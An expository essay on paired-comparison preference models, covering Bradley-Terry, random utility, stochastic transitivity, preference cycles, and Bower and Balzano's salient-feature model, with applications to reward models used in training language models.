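# Can feature-based models explain cycles and inconsistencies in human preference comparisons?

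## Pairwise choices, random utility and the kinds of inconsistency

A paired comparison is a judgment between two items, such as which of two drinks tastes better or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Researchers have collected such judgments for about a century. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) lists examples that include beverages, lotteries, typewriter ribbons and moral values. The method is popular because people find it easier to pick from a pair than to put a long list in order. But the answers can be inconsistent. A group may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This is called a preference cycle, and no ranking of the three items agrees with all three choices. Pairwise choices can also be consistent with each other but contradict the order that people give when they see every item at once.

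Inconsistencies in preference comparisons have two broad explanations. One is that each item has a fairly stable worth, and the inconsistencies come from noise in people's answers or disagreement between people. The other is that different pairs draw attention to different features, so people compare two equally priced shoes on width and two equally wide shoes on price. Telling these explanations apart requires a little mathematics to work out what each one rules out.

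### One score per item

The standard model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and Zermelo had already proposed in 1929. Every item has a fixed score s, and

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))).

The log odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) then equal s(A) − s(B). A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical answers even though one likes all the items and the other dislikes all of them.

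In the version with features, an item's score is a weighted sum of its measured properties, s(A) = β₁x₁(A) + β₂x₂(A) + …, where the weights β are estimated. In Cattelan's running example, 303 surveyed students in Vienna compared six European universities two at a time. In a feature model of those data (with normal noise instead of Bradley-Terry's logistic curve), being in a Latin country lowered a university's score by 0.84, and good Italian raised Milan's score by 1.00 for the students who had it. A feature model can score an item that nobody has compared yet, which plain Bradley-Terry cannot do.

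Adding features to the Bradley-Terry model does not let it represent any inconsistency that the plain version rules out, because the weights are the same for every pair and each item still gets one score. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, identify the underlying assumption that people compare two items using the same features they would use to rank the whole set. Their salient-feature model drops this assumption and lets the features vary from pair to pair.

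Bradley-Terry is also the usual basis for reward models, which score an AI system's outputs during training. A labeller sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. The reward model r gives each response a number, and training adjusts r to minimise the average loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic curve that turns a score gap into a probability. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Koyejo's course slides, *Human Preference Models*, equate utility in choice theory with reward in reinforcement learning. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no set of scores fits the data, this training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones (in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between distributions),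 with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Training therefore returns scores even when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if three responses beat one another in a cycle, each by two to one, and all three pairs are compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal and the reward model predicts a 50% chance of either response being chosen in every pair.

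### Two senses of random utility

A random-utility model assumes that each item gets a randomly drawn utility at each choice and that the person picks the item with the higher utility. The term has a narrow and a wide sense, and random utility can explain cycles only in the wide one.

In the narrow sense of random utility, each item A has a fixed utility u(A), and each choice adds independent noise from the same distribution to every item's utility. Extreme-value (Gumbel) noise gives the Bradley-Terry model, and normal noise gives the common form of Thurstone's 1927 model. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) give a short proof in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no such model can produce a cycle. The difference between two independent draws from one distribution is symmetric around zero, so A beats B more than half the time exactly when u(A) exceeds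 u(B). The pairwise preferences therefore follow the order of the utilities.

The proof requires the noise to be identically distributed as well as independent. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with Efron's dice. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, die B has six 3s, die C has two 6s and four 2s, and die D has three 5s and three 1s. When any two are rolled, the higher number wins. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each die's roll is a random "utility" independent of the others, but the majority preferences still form a cycle.

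The wide sense allows any joint distribution of utilities without exact ties. Each draw of utilities ranks the items, and the choice depends only on that ranking. Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that a set of pairwise probabilities comes from such a model if and only if it comes from a probability distribution over rankings. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) restates the theorem. The distribution over rankings may describe a population whose members rank things differently, or one person whose ranking changes from day to day.

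Saying that cycles are "just noise" can therefore mean two things. In the narrow sense, it means that every majority cycle is an accident of small samples. In the wide sense, majority cycles can be real and lasting, as long as each person has a transitive ranking when they choose.

### Three grades of transitivity

When preferences are probabilistic, transitivity comes in degrees. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C with probability at least one half. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that this probability be at least the smaller of the first two, and strong stochastic transitivity requires that it be at least the larger. Each condition implies the weaker ones. Definitions of the moderate condition vary slightly, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) requires a probability strictly greater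 than the smaller one unless all three probabilities are equal.

Here is an invented triad, that is, three items for which all three pairs have been compared:

P(A over B) = 0.9, P(B over C) = 0.6, P(A over C) = 0.7.

The example passes the weak grade, since 0.7 is above one half, and the moderate grade, since 0.7 is above 0.6. It fails the strong grade, which requires at least 0.9. The choices still rank A first, B second and C third, so there is no cycle. The only oddity is that A is chosen less often over C than over B, even though C ranks below B.

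Bradley-Terry cannot produce this triad. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then s(A) ≥ s(B) ≥ s(C). The gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Since a larger gap always means a higher probability, P(A over C) is at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C). This satisfies the strong grade, which implies the other grades. Thurstone's model with identical independent noise satisfies them for the same reason. Bradley-Terry also fixes P(A over C) exactly, because odds multiply along a chain. Here, odds of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 multiply to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%, which is well above the invented 70%.

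Failing the strong grade is still only weak evidence against stable utilities. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) reports a theorem of He and Natenzon that the moderate grade holds exactly when the probabilities have the form F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)), where F is a symmetric increasing curve and d is a distance between the two items. Each item's utility is fixed, but the same utility gap has less effect on the choice probability when the items are farther apart, as one would expect if they are harder to compare. The invented triad fits this form with a logistic F, utilities of 3.45, 1.26 and 0 for A, B and C, and distances of 1 from A to B, 3.1 from B to C and 4.08 from A to C.

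Bower and Balzano open their paper with an example from an earlier study, in which respondents judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. District A beat B in 100% of comparisons, B beat C in 67% and A beat C in 70%. Bower and Balzano attribute the pattern to features that stand out in some pairs and not in others. They may well be right, but the triad violates only the strong form of stochastic transitivity, and the majority judgments are transitive.

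Strong stochastic transitivity also has a practical advantage. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that it gives enough structure to estimate a whole table of pairwise probabilities from limited data, whereas the moderate and weak forms alone do not allow meaningful estimation.

### What a mixture of rankings allows

The wide sense of random utility is permissive, but it has a limit, and the limit is easy to derive. Take one ranking of three items and look at three statements: A over B, B over C, C over A. They cannot all be true, since that would be a cycle. They cannot all be false either, since that would be the same cycle in reverse. So in any ranking either one or two of them are true. Now average over any mixture of rankings whatever. An average of ones and twos lies between 1 and 2, hence

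1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. For up to five items it is also sufficient, meaning that if it holds for every triad, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the probabilities. Beyond five items further conditions are needed, and their number grows quickly. *Testing transitivity of preferences* gives 910 inequalities for six items and 87,472 for seven.

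Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the limit with two academic advisers. Jim lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) 20 times out of 30, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times out of 30. She explains this apparently irrational pattern by saying that she always takes the place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, which gives the distance orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each of her three majority choices agrees with two of these orders, so each has probability 2/3. The three probabilities sum to exactly 2, the most the triangle inequality allows.

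Bob's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Any mixture that matched his first two figures would place A above C at least 80% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, and those of Jim's adviser do the reverse, so neither condition implies the other. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) therefore uses both to check the choices of 20 language models.

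The moderate grade, by contrast, guarantees the triangle inequality. If P(A over C) is at least the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over C), the sum is at most 1 plus the larger of them, which cannot exceed 2. The invented triad satisfies the inequality, with a sum of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8. A population in which 50% rank the items ABC, 20% ACB, 20% CAB and 10% BCA reproduces it exactly. The triad is therefore consistent with the wide model, although it refutes the narrow one.

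Passing either test on a single triad doesn't mean much, because three probabilities picked uniformly at random satisfy the triangle inequality two times out of three and weak stochastic transitivity three times out of four. With more items, the triangle inequality has to hold for every triad at once, so passing it means more.

### When one score per item fits exactly

Bradley-Terry requires more than strong transitivity, and the additional requirement can be tested exactly. If L(A, B) is the log odds of choosing A over B, the cycle sum for three items is L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A). Under Bradley-Terry, each item has a score s and L(A, B) = s(A) − s(B), so the cycle sum is s(A) − s(B) + s(B) − s(C) + s(C) − s(A) = 0. The sum is also zero for longer cycles.

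The converse also holds. Suppose every cycle sum is zero. Let any item R have the score s(R) = 0, and let every other item X have the score s(X) = L(X, R). For any two items X and Y, the cycle through X, Y and R gives L(X, Y) + L(Y, R) + L(R, X) = 0. Since L(R, X) = −L(X, R), we get L(X, Y) = s(X) − s(Y), which is Bradley-Terry. If some pairs are missing from the data, the score of X is the sum of the log odds along any chain of compared pairs from X to R, and every chain gives the same score because the cycle sums are zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove an equivalent condition, that the odds for each pair must be a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each item. The two conditions are equivalent because taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference of scores.

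If a judge answers each of the three questions in a triad once, independently, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" is exp(cycle sum) times as likely as the reverse cycle. Under Bradley-Terry the cycle sum is zero, so the two cycles are equally likely. For the invented triad the cycle sum is 1.76, so the first cycle is nearly six times as likely as the reverse.

| Triad | P(A over B), P(B over C), P(A over C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle sum (1 to 2 allowed) | Cycle sum |
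|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.90, 0.60, 0.93 | pass | pass | pass | 1.57 | 0 |
| Strong, but no scores fit | 0.60, 0.60, 0.90 | pass | pass | pass | 1.30 | −1.39 |
| Invented triad | 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 | pass | pass | fail | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Bob's adviser | 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 | pass | fail | fail | 2.10 | 3.55 |
| Jim's adviser | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | fail | fail | fail | 2.00 | 2.08 |

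Only the last row contains a preference cycle, although four of the five triads have a nonzero cycle sum. In real data the estimated sum is never exactly zero, so it must be compared with its sampling error. Among the Vienna students, excluding those with no preference, St. Gallen beat Barcelona 144 to 134, Barcelona beat Milan 132 to 104 and St. Gallen beat Milan 140 to 135. The cycle sum is 0.27, with a standard error of roughly 0.21 if the answers are treated as independent, so a model with one score per university fits these choices adequately.

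### Four things called inconsistency

Writers on the subject use "inconsistent" for at least four patterns, which call for different data and count against different models.

The mildest kind of inconsistency is a reversal, where the same person sees the same pair twice and answers differently. Every model above predicts reversals whenever a choice probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Reversals can be frequent without any cycles, as in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, where participants chose between the options in each pair up to 15 times.

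A cycle within one person is more serious, but a single round of answers is weak evidence of one. Three yes-or-no answers have eight possible patterns, two of them cyclic, so someone who answers by tossing a coin will cycle a quarter of the time. Even a judge who obeys Bradley-Terry perfectly, with the probabilities in the first row of the table, will cycle in about 7% of single rounds. Testing whether a person's majority choices form a cycle requires repeating each pair many times. Even if they do, the person may have had a transitive ranking on every occasion, as Jim's adviser did. Experimenters still dispute whether individuals cycle in any stronger sense than she does.

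Pooled majorities can cycle even when no individual's preferences do. If we replace the adviser's three teaching days with three voters who hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the majorities are the same. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since 1785. We cannot distinguish this case from a population of people who each cycle if the data set records which response won but not who judged it.

The last pattern is the pairwise inconsistency, in which the direct comparison of two items contradicts their order in an overall ranking. The ranking may come from people who sorted the whole list, or from model scores fitted to all the pairs. The Vienna data contain one. More students chose St. Gallen over Barcelona than the other way round, but Thurstone's model, fitted to all 15 pairs, puts Barcelona very slightly ahead (0.333 against 0.325, with standard errors of about 0.04). That gap is far too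 small to need explaining, and the majority choices form a consistent order from London down to Stockholm.

Every preference cycle includes at least one pairwise inconsistency, because no ranking can agree with every preference in the cycle. But pairwise inconsistencies can also occur without a cycle, so a model can improve on Bradley-Terry by predicting them correctly even when the data contain no cycles.

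## The case that noise and disagreement between people are enough

Pooled data can contain a preference cycle even if no one has cyclic preferences. In Condorcet's paradox, three annotators have the stable rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so 2/3 of them prefer A to B, 2/3 prefer B to C, and 2/3 prefer C to A. These proportions sum to 2, the maximum the triangle inequality allows. A researcher who saw only the pooled votes might conclude that people judge each pair by a different standard.

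This explanation assumes only that annotators differ and sometimes make mistakes, which is plainly true. Whether it is enough depends on how much inconsistency those differences and mistakes can produce.

### Which disagreements produce a cycle

Of the six possible rankings of three responses, ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", and the other three each agree with one. If a share w of the population holds one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, then

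P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) = 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w.

A cycle in this direction needs all three probabilities to be above one half, so their sum must exceed 1.5 and w must exceed one half. No single ranking can be held by a majority of people either, because the pairwise majorities would then match it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle.

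The annotators can also be noisy. Suppose each of the three follows the Bradley-Terry model, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. Each then prefers a response to the one they rank just below it 73% of the time, and their first choice to their third 88% of the time. The pooled probability of A over B is the average of 73%, 73% and 12%, which is 53%, and the same holds for B over C and C over A. So pooling people who each follow Bradley-Terry can produce a cycle, which a single Bradley-Terry model cannot.

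Some common models of disagreement cannot produce cycles, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove that if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the population average, then majorities follow the average utilities, which put all the items in one order. The result covers the usual economic model in which tastes follow a normal distribution. The symmetry must hold for all the items together, so that anyone who likes A more than average and C less has a counterpart with the opposite tastes. The example with three noisy annotators lacks this symmetry, so a cycle is possible. Each response's utilities of 2, 1 and 0 are symmetric when considered alone, but no annotator's ranking is the reverse of another's.

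Disagreement can also produce pairwise inconsistencies without a cycle. If 50% of a population rank the responses ABC, 49% BCA and 1% ACB, then A beats both B and C with 51% of the vote, and B beats C with 99%. The majorities therefore rank A first, B second and C third. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison puts B first and predicts that A beats B only 33% of the time, because the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate, which is 74% for B and 51% for A. The fitted ranking contradicts the direct vote on A and B, although nobody changed their standard from one pair to the next.

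### How often cycles should appear

Liu and colleagues ask when a reward model can represent pooled preferences. They require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward, by any margin. They prove that if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules it out because each response in the cycle would need a higher reward than the next, and so a higher reward than itself. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. We can give it the highest reward, remove it and repeat with the rest. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so it is enough to check triads.

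They then calculate the probability of a cycle when three or more annotators each rank n responses. If every ranking is equally likely, this probability is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so it approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

A rough calculation shows that even three annotators are likely to produce a cycle when they rank many responses. On any given triad, they produce one only if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverses of those three. That accounts for 12 of the 216 equally likely combinations, or 1 in 18. If n responses are divided into n/3 separate triads, the chance that none of them cycles is (17/18)^(n/3). With 150 responses, the chance of at least one cycle is therefore 94%, even without counting the triads that overlap.

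The number of responses drives this result, and adding annotators can have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the Luce model, in which every response has a weight λ within fixed bounds. Each annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. In this model, a random annotator ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). That is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ as the score, so the population as a whole has no cycle. The cycles come from using a small panel, and if the weights differ, a large enough panel gets rid of them. (If all the weights are equal, every pair is an exact tie in the population, and the majorities are random however many people vote.)

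Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences. Under the Luce model, this conclusion holds for the panel's majority preferences, but a reward model that ignored the panel's cycles and recovered the weights would describe the population exactly. The theorem therefore gives better evidence that cycles can arise by chance in sampling than that one score per response is inadequate.

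### Richer representations and the cost of disagreement

In a reward model, a neural network usually turns the prompt and response into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a final layer turns the embedding into a score. Two responses with the same embedding get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how this constraint affects the model's fit to pooled preferences when each annotator's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities.

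Let p be the pooled probability for a pair and q the reward model's prediction. Let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one. The excess loss is the training loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every p. Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They call the first term the embedding loss. It measures the information that disappears when different responses share an embedding. The second term is the agreement cost, which measures how badly the scores fit the preferences that the embedding can still distinguish.

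Their example is the cycle with majorities of 2/3. Responses A, B and C have the two-digit codes 10, 01 and 11. An embedding that keeps only the first digit gives A and C the same code. Since B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, averaging gives p̃ = 1/2 for every pair. The agreement cost is then zero, and the embedding loss is 0.057 per pair of different responses (in natural-log units). An embedding that keeps both digits has no embedding loss, but it preserves the cycle, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the agreement cost is 0.057.

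A richer embedding cannot do worse than a coarser one if it keeps all the coarser one's distinctions and the scores fit as well as possible. Any reward that can be computed from the coarser embedding can also be computed from the richer one, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Dong and colleagues argue that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one, but their theorems show only that, as the embedding gets richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises.

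The bound on the agreement cost also depends on cycle sums. It is one eighteenth of the average squared cycle sum over triads, with less weight on triads that contain a lopsided pair. The invented triad from the previous section would add to the cost because its cycle sum is nonzero, even though it has no preference cycle. A rising agreement cost therefore doesn't show that the data contain cycles.

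Dong and colleagues tested their account on simulated annotators and three real data sets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). They embedded the items with pretrained sentence encoders, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one score to each group of items with the same embedding. In every data set, the embedding loss fell and the agreement loss rose as they added dimensions, and the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They plot the losses without giving the values, and they do not count the cycles in the real data.

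A perfect fit cannot get worse with a richer embedding, so something else must explain the intermediate minimum. Dong and colleagues fitted the scores by gradient descent, which may not have reached the best fit when there were many groups. They also ran a version for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that version, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so the rewards never adapted to the richer embedding.

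The Jester and Sushi results show that disagreement between people is enough on its own to make real preferences fit a single score imperfectly. Dong and colleagues derived the comparisons from each person's own ratings or ranking, so no individual's comparisons can contain a cycle, yet the agreement cost still rises as the embedding separates more items. Because the comparisons were derived this way, these two data sets cannot show whether people would produce cycles if they judged the pairs directly.

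### Several rankings in one language model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) also applies the mixture idea to choices that all come from one source. The researchers asked seven open-weight language models to compare 50 items two at a time on each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine experiment), the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair in both orders and under four versions of the prompt.

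Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. They measured how far each triad fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the average shortfall with simulations of such a ranking. The real shortfalls were larger in nearly every case, even with the prompt and the order held fixed. Some triads were outright cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues say this rules out all random-utility models, but they mean only those in the narrow sense. The mixture they propose is itself a random-utility model in the wide sense.

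The mixture has up to five components. Component k has a weight πₖ, a Bradley-Terry score θₖ for every item and a probability αₖ of answering at random. Each choice comes from one randomly drawn component, so

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₖ(i) − θₖ(j))].

A model with this many parameters could easily overfit. To check, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with or without random answers. The largest gains came on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Jokes and cities showed little or no gain, even though the fits gave most of the models more than one component on both tasks.

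The number of components isn't closely related to the size of the inconsistencies either. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall exceeds the noise prediction by 0.077, compared with 0.019 for GPT-OSS 20B, yet the fitted model has one component for OLMo and two for GPT-OSS. A one-component model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so the fitted model doesn't explain OLMo's violations.

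These results are also only indirect evidence about people. Repeated answers from one language model cannot reflect disagreement between annotators in the ordinary sense. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the components come from the many authors and annotators behind the training data, but acknowledge that they have not validated the components independently. Some components look more like confusion than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component ranks Denver 41st by population among the 50 cities, while two smaller components rank it third.

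Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine and got three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favours children and pregnant women, and the second favours doctors and executives over them. This is a plausible picture of moral disagreement, but they tested predictions of withheld choices only for the language models. They also compared the mixture only with single rankings, so its better predictions aren't evidence for it over a model in which attention shifts from pair to pair.

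### What this view recommends for reward models

If inconsistencies come from disagreement between people, fitting one score to their pooled comparisons amounts to holding a vote, so developers should choose the voting rule deliberately.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend the usual practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) of fitting one score to each response. They point out that developers usually collect at most one label for each pair of responses. With such data, if one response wins all its comparisons, the fit gives it the highest reward. When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with a single majority label before fitting. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the population where 50% of people rank the responses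 ABC, 49% BCA and 1% ACB, this puts A first, because majorities prefer A to both B and C.

However, their guarantee for single labels covers only the recorded labels. If a different random member of that population labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons 26% of the time and B wins both of its own 49% of the time. So the reward model will usually not rank the population's majority winner first.

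Majority rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Adapting an example from Aouad and colleagues, suppose 70% of users prefer a response to the alternative by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer the alternative by 10 units. On average, users are 2.3 units worse off with the response. But people choose the response 51% of the time, so the standard fit gives it the higher reward. Aouad and colleagues show that when differences between the features of two responses follow a normal distribution, the standard fit gives less weight to users whose choices are more predictable, so the users with the strongest preferences get the least weight.

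Their remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the usual loss with one that counts how often the losing response gets the higher reward. When tastes vary symmetrically, it correctly ranks responses by average utility. In a test on simulated personas calibrated to real users, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the 70%/30% example, where tastes are lopsided and the majority favours the worse response.

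Liu and colleagues favour dropping the single score and training the language model to maximise its worst-case chance of winning a comparison. When three responses form a cycle with majorities of 2/3, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. If one response beats every other, the solution is to always give that response, even if the others form a cycle. In their example, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote.

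A mixture of reward models would preserve the disagreement by keeping a separate score for each group of annotators. Aouad and colleagues note that the components of such a mixture are often impossible to identify, and that estimating them often requires several choices from each person. Developers would therefore need to record who made each comparison. They would still have to decide which group's score to use for a given user.

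### Where the explanation fails

Because of the triangle inequality, no mixture of rankings can produce a cycle whose three probabilities add up to more than 2. Adding Bradley-Terry noise to each annotator doesn't change this limit, because each noisy annotator still satisfies the inequality and so does their average. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 70% of the vote, the sum is 2.1, so no population of consistent people could produce this cycle, however large or divided it is. For a longer cycle of k items, a ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of the k choices, so equal majorities can be as large as (k − 1)/k, which is 75% for four items and 80% for five.

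This limit permits any cycle of three in which no majority exceeds 2/3, and a violation is hard to establish with few votes. If all three observed majorities are 70%, it takes about 250 independent votes on each pair to put the sum two standard errors above 2. Data with one label per pair cannot test the limit for individual triads.

The limit also assumes that the same mixture of rankings produces the choices on all three pairs. If different groups of annotators judge different pairs, the sum can reach 3 without anyone being inconsistent, so a fair test must assign annotators to pairs at random. If the sum still exceeds 2 by more than sampling error, disagreement and ordinary noise cannot explain it, and the way the options are paired must be affecting how people judge them.

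## The salient-feature model

Bower and Balzano offer one account of how the pairing of items could affect people's judgments. In their salient-feature model, everyone has the same stable tastes, but people who see only two items compare them only on the features that stand out between them. If people could rank the whole set at once, they would use every feature. The aim is to recover that ranking from the pairwise choices. Cycles and pairwise inconsistencies come from leaving features out, so they would persist however many times people judged each pair.

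### How the model predicts a choice

The researcher starts with d measured features for every item, such as the price and width of a shoe. Uᵢₖ is the value of feature k for item i. Each feature also has an unknown weight wₖ, which stays the same for every pair and every person. The selection function τ lists the features that people use for each pair, and the researcher has to specify it before fitting anything. The log odds of choosing item i over item j are then

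Σ wₖ(Uᵢₖ − Uⱼₖ), summed over the features k in τ(i, j),

and the usual logistic curve turns these log odds into a probability. If τ contains every feature for every pair, the result is the Bradley-Terry model with features, or the all-feature model for short. An item's full-feature utility is Σ wₖUᵢₖ over all d features, and the model treats the order of these utilities as the true ranking.

Leaving features out of some comparisons can produce a cycle. For three shoes, A's price minus B's, plus B's minus C's, plus C's minus A's, is always zero. In the all-feature model the same is true of every feature, so the cycle sum is zero. But if people notice price only when they compare A with B, that price difference enters the cycle sum without the other two to cancel it.

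### The top-t rule

The theory allows any selection function. For their experiments, Bower and Balzano use a "top-t" rule, which selects the t features with the largest "sample variance" between the two items. If the items have values x and y on a feature, and μ is the mean of x and y, this variance is

((x − μ)² + (y − μ)²)/2.

Both values lie |x − y|/2 from their mean, so their variance is (x − y)²/4. The rule therefore selects the t features with the largest absolute differences.

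Top-1 selection ignores the feature weights, so if two items differ most on a feature with zero weight, it predicts a 50% chance of choosing either one, even if one item is better on every other feature.

The top-t rule also doesn't quite match the theory behind it. Bower and Balzano suggest that people consider all the features when nothing stands out, as with two similar-looking legislative districts, but top-t selects the same number of features for every pair.

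### A worked cycle

Take three items with three features each, A = (2, 1, 0), B = (0, 2, 1) and C = (1, 0, 2), and let the weights be 1.2, 1 and 0.9. The full-feature utility of A is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 1 = 3.4. The same calculation gives 2.9 for B and 3.0 for C, so the true ranking is A, C, B. Under top-1 selection, people compare each pair on only one feature.

| Choice | Gaps on features 1, 2, 3 | Log odds from the largest gap | Probability with top-1 | Probability with all features |
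|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2, −1, −1 | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 0.917 | 0.622 |
| B over C | −1, 2, −1 | 2 × 1 = 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.475 |
| C over A | −1, −1, 2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.858 | 0.401 |

Top-1 selection produces a preference cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The last two choices are pairwise inconsistencies because they contradict the true ranking, which is A, then C, then B.

The three probabilities add up to 2.66, which breaks the triangle inequality, so disagreement between people with consistent rankings cannot explain this cycle. The cycle sum is 2.4 + 2.0 + 1.8 = 6.2. Someone who judged each pair once would give cyclic answers 69% of the time. Larger weights would bring the sum of the three probabilities as close to 3 as we like.

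The cycle also occurs with top-2 selection. The two smaller gaps in each pair are tied, so the rule needs a tie-break. Adding either gap leaves the direction of every choice unchanged, and the probabilities still sum to at least 2.14. The cycle disappears only when people use all three features.

The top-t rule needs at least three features to produce a cycle. Suppose there are only two, both with some weight and both scored so that higher is better. Under top-1 selection, A beats B if the larger gap favours A. The sum of the two gaps then also favours A, because the smaller gap cannot outweigh the larger one. The majority choices therefore follow the order of the items' unweighted totals, which cannot contain a cycle. Under this rule, people who compare shoes only on width and price can contradict their overall ranking, but they cannot choose in a cycle.

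The units also affect which features the rule selects. Suppose we measure feature 2 in units a third as large, so that its values triple and its weight falls from 1 to 1/3. The items, people's tastes and every full-feature utility stay the same. But feature 2 now has the largest gap in every pair, so B beats A with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.881, and A beats C with probability 0.731. The cycle disappears, and the choices rank the items B, A, C.

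For this reason, Bower and Balzano standardise the features in their real data, dividing each by its standard deviation in the training set. This puts the features on a similar scale, but it makes the gaps between items depend on which other items are in the set. Adding one very expensive shoe would shrink the price gaps between all the others, and could change the predicted choice between two cheap shoes.

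### Fitting the weights

Fitting is easy because the selection happens first. For each comparison, the researcher subtracts one item's features from the other's and sets the unselected differences to zero. Call the resulting list of numbers x. The log odds are then w·x, the sum of each weight times its entry in x, so finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. The loss is the same as for a reward model. Its curvature for one comparison, in any direction v, is p(1 − p)(v·x)², where p is the predicted probability. That is never negative, so the loss is convex and a fitting algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best fit. (Makhijani and Ugander proved that a class of models that can represent cycles lacks this property, but the salient-feature model is outside that class.)

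We can recover the true ranking in the worked example from the cyclic choices alone. With enough comparisons, the observed log odds will be close to 2.4, 2.0 and 1.8. Each comes from a gap of 2 on a single feature, so halving them gives weights of about 1.2, 1 and 0.9. We can then use these weights to compute the full-feature utilities, which give the ranking A, C, B.

Plain Bradley-Terry also returns the order A, C, B in this example if people compare the three pairs equally often. But it gives the items almost equal scores, and its predictions for the three pairs all lie between 50% and 53%. Unlike plain Bradley-Terry, the salient-feature model can predict the actual choices here and estimate how far apart the items are.

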